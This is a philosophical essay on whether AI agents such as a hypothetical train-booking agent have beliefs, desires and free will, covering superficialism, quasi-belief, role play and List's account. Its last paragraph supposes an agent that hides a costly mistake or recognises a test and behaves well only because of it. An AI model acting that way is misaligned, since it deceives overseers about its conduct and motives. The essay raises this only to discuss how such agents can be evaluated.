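Eric Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism about belief, because he thinks that superficial facts entirely determine what a creature believes. These are facts about how it behaves, how it would behave and what it consciously experiences, as opposed to deep facts about its neural or cognitive architecture. He allows for transitions between mental states, such as drawing a conclusion, but understands these in terms of the behaviour and experience they lead to. On his view, a creature believes something if its dispositions are close enough to the pattern we associate with that belief. He doesn't define belief, as an interpretationist would, by what an ideal interpreter would say or by how well a hypothesis predicts.

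One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. On his view, she has some of the dispositions of a believer and lacks others, and once we have described them, there is no further fact about whether she really believes the races are equally intelligent. We could say the same of an AI booking agent that reports the 9:40 as cancelled but keeps including it in its plans.

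Schwitzgebel also predicts that people will start to call machines believers as the machines behave more like believers, without waiting for a discovery about their architecture. Doing so will become natural and useful, and if behaviour is what matters, it will also be correct. He thinks robots and language models may soon qualify and perhaps already do. If belief also requires conscious experience, the decision will be harder, because people may reasonably disagree about whether the most advanced systems are conscious.

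Henry Shevlin (2026) describes language models as "minimal cognitive agents" and explicitly treats belief as a matter of degree. A model can then have some of what it takes to believe without having all that a person has. This suits systems whose abilities are uneven. The booking agent may be as reliable as any clerk about which trains are running, yet show nothing like a clerk's surprise when a cancelled train arrives. A single grade would hide this difference, so a graded account is useful only if it specifies what the grades measure.

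Some critics also use unevenness to argue against ascribing minds to models at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the robustness strategy. Critics try to undercut one reason for thinking that a model has a mind by showing that its humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases. A functionalist could answer that the model has the right inner states but something interferes with their effects. Interpretationists and superficialists can't give this answer as easily, because on their views a system that would behave erratically in enough situations has fewer beliefs for that reason.

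### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining a new term. A system has a quasi-belief that the 9:40 is cancelled if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes this. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. Interpretationists give the same account of belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the systems we talk to are at least "quasi-agents". Chalmers answers the objection that models are too inconsistent even for this by arguing that they are consistent over a large enough core of subjects.

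The term "quasi-belief" lets two engineers who disagree about machine minds discuss whether an agent quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use. The term could mislead people if they took "it has quasi-beliefs" to mean "it has only quasi-beliefs", which Chalmers has not argued for.

Critics have also complained that the definition replaces one loaded word with another. People learned to interpret behaviour by watching humans and animals, and they may carry the same expectations over to systems that act like us in familiar cases and very strangely in others. If "belief" needs a cautious prefix, perhaps "behaviour" does too. One can reply that "behaviour" here means only what anyone can record, such as the characters a model produced or the ticket an agent bought. That answers the complaint about the word, but calling the behaviour interpretable is still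 risky, because an interpreter who sees a few familiar answers tends to assume the rest of the human pattern. Someone who ascribes quasi-beliefs should therefore say which situations she has checked.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers's notion of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires covers too much. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He is right that the new terms postpone the question of what "belief" refers to, but Chalmers introduced them for that purpose.

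### What is it that believes?

So far "the agent" has stood for whatever has the belief. Yet a company may run one language model for thousands of travellers at the same moment, and some of them will be asking about a different 9:40. Chalmers considers several candidates for what we talk to:

| Candidate | What it is | Could it believe that today's 9:40 is cancelled? |
|---|---|---|
| the model | the weights, which all conversations share | hardly, since only some conversations contain the notice |
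| a hardware instance | a particular machine that runs the model | hardly, since it may serve many conversations at once and only part of each |
| a virtual instance | one running copy, which can move between machines | yes, while it runs |
| a thread | a conversation and its memory, which successive computations extend | yes, and it could go on believing this if the company changed the model |

He favours virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but it is still a real object that we can fill and empty. The comparison shows that something can persist without staying on one machine, but not that a thread has a mind, because a cart only needs to keep a list.

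Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that both the model and the thread matter. One copy's answers usually helped predict another's even when the two had reasoned about a case differently, as we would expect if copies of one model share many beliefs. Predictions were generally better when the answers followed the same piece of reasoning. We might therefore say that the model believes trains run on rails, while only the thread believes this morning's 9:40 is cancelled.

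Another candidate is the character that a model plays. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage us to see language models as more like people than they are. He and two colleagues later proposed that we describe a chatbot as playing a role, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A model says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names the object as, say, a mouse. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits the same answers. The model seems not to have settled on an object until it had to name one, whereas a person playing honestly would have one in mind from the start.

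The engineer can therefore test the agent by rerunning its last step a hundred times. If it avoids the 9:40 every time but chooses the coach in only half of the runs, it has a settled belief about the train but no settled preference for the coach.

Role play is less helpful as a general reason to deny that anything in the system has beliefs. An actor can play Macbeth without wanting the Scottish crown, but an actor who played a booking clerk so well that he sold valid tickets all day would have to know about the trains. In an AI system, if the model doesn't have this knowledge, perhaps the character does. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the plausibility of this view against Jonathan Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Birch thinks that several models in different places may contribute to one character, so no single, continuous thing with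 a mind is identical with the character. The shopping cart is a partial answer to him, because a continuous record that steers the replies might be enough for believing something about a train, even if having experiences requires more.

### Free will by the best explanation

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) extends Dennett's method from belief to free will, the notion the two-dimensional approach began with. List holds that an entity has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those states make the difference to its actions. He decides whether an AI system meets these three conditions by asking whether our best explanation of its behavior treats it as meeting them.

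A program that follows fixed rules may seem to have no alternatives. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Let $s$ be a complete description of the agent's computer, let $T(s)$ be the state that must come next, and let $\sigma(s)$ be the coarser description in terms of goals, beliefs and actions. Two complete states may look the same at the coarser level and still lead to different actions:

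$$\sigma(s_1) = \sigma(s_2) \quad\text{but}\quad \sigma(T(s_1)) \neq \sigma(T(s_2)).$$

The description "The agent wants to arrive by noon and believes that the 9:40 is cancelled" might fit both $s_1$, which leads to the 9:10, and $s_2$, which leads to the coach. The agent's beliefs and desires leave both actions open. An incompatibilist will object that the agent was in $s_1$ and so was always going to book the 9:10. List thinks that this fact belongs to the wrong level, because we explain choices by reasons and not by the state of each circuit. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes at a coarse level, but we don't use beliefs and desires to explain how it lands.

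List uses two conditional claims for the condition about control. If the agent hadn't intended to book the 9:10, it wouldn't have booked it, and with that intention, it would also have booked it in other, similar circumstances. The computer's exact state usually fails as an explanation because the agent would have made the same booking from many slightly different states. List attributes free will to the whole choosing system, not to the phone or computer that runs it.

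Deery's method instead starts from the feeling of freedom and looks for the property that normally accompanies or causes it in people, so a discovery about people could change what an AI needs to be free. Suppose psychologists found that human choosing always depends on imagining later regret. On Deery's natural-kind view, this might count against an agent that never imagines regret. For List, it would matter only if we couldn't explain the agent as a chooser without supposing that it imagines regret. List's test is easier to apply to a machine, but it is less securely tied to what people have been talking about when they call one another free.

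List allows two readings of the test. Dennett treats a good explanation as what makes something an agent. List points out that we could instead treat it as an indicator of agency, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself that ability. On the second reading, the success of the explanation has the same role as an appearance does for Chalmers and Deery, and we still have to say which property it indicates. List's conditions partly answer this, but one of them requires mental states to make a difference to action, which brings back part of a causal profile.

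### The look-up machine and the booking agent

Block's imaginary machine, which finds every reply in an enormous list, separates these accounts more sharply than the booking agent does.

| Account | The look-up machine | The booking agent | What the account gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| interpretationism | has beliefs, unless we add a condition about its insides | believes that the 9:40 is cancelled and wants an arrival by noon, if this predicts its actions best | the possibility that something with all the right behaviour has no beliefs |
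| superficialism | has beliefs if behaviour is enough, but not fully if experience counts | believes it, with the same proviso | architecture as anything more than a clue to behaviour and experience |
| a graded view | depends on what the grades measure | believes it to some degree | a plain yes or no |
| quasi-belief | has quasi-beliefs | has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires | an answer about what "belief" refers to |
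| role play | presents a character that seems to believe things | plays a clerk who believes it | a clear believer, unless characters can be believers |
| List's test | probably lacks control through its own beliefs | may qualify, if its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it books | independence from facts about causes |

Lederman and Mahowald say that someone who took ELIZA for a thinker would be wrong, because describing it as a look-up table predicts its mistakes better. Block's machine makes no such mistakes. To predict what it says by treating it as a look-up table, we would need its impossibly long list. The hypothesis that it believes what it says is easy to use and accurate for as long as the conversation lasts, so the machine has beliefs by their three criteria.

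An interpretationist could accept this and add, as Dennett did about similar cases, that no such machine could exist, so any real system with the right behaviour must have a more interesting organisation. But Block's reply about merely possible machines also applies here. The interpretationist could instead borrow the condition Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use to exclude marionettes. This answer is more plausible, but it makes belief depend on where the system's behaviour comes from as well as on how well an interpretation fits it.

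The booking agent passes the behavioural tests more easily, at least for belief. For desire, what interpretationists give up has practical consequences. Suppose that wanting to help and wanting to seem helpful would lead the agent to act the same way in every situation it could meet. Then an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour must say there is no fact about which it wants, unless one desire is more reasonable to ascribe. If the two desires would lead to different behaviour in some situation, the engineer can stage that situation, perhaps by giving the agent a chance to hide a costly mistake. But if the agent recognises the test and behaves well only because of it, she will need evidence from inside the system, even if she thinks behaviour determines what the agent wants.
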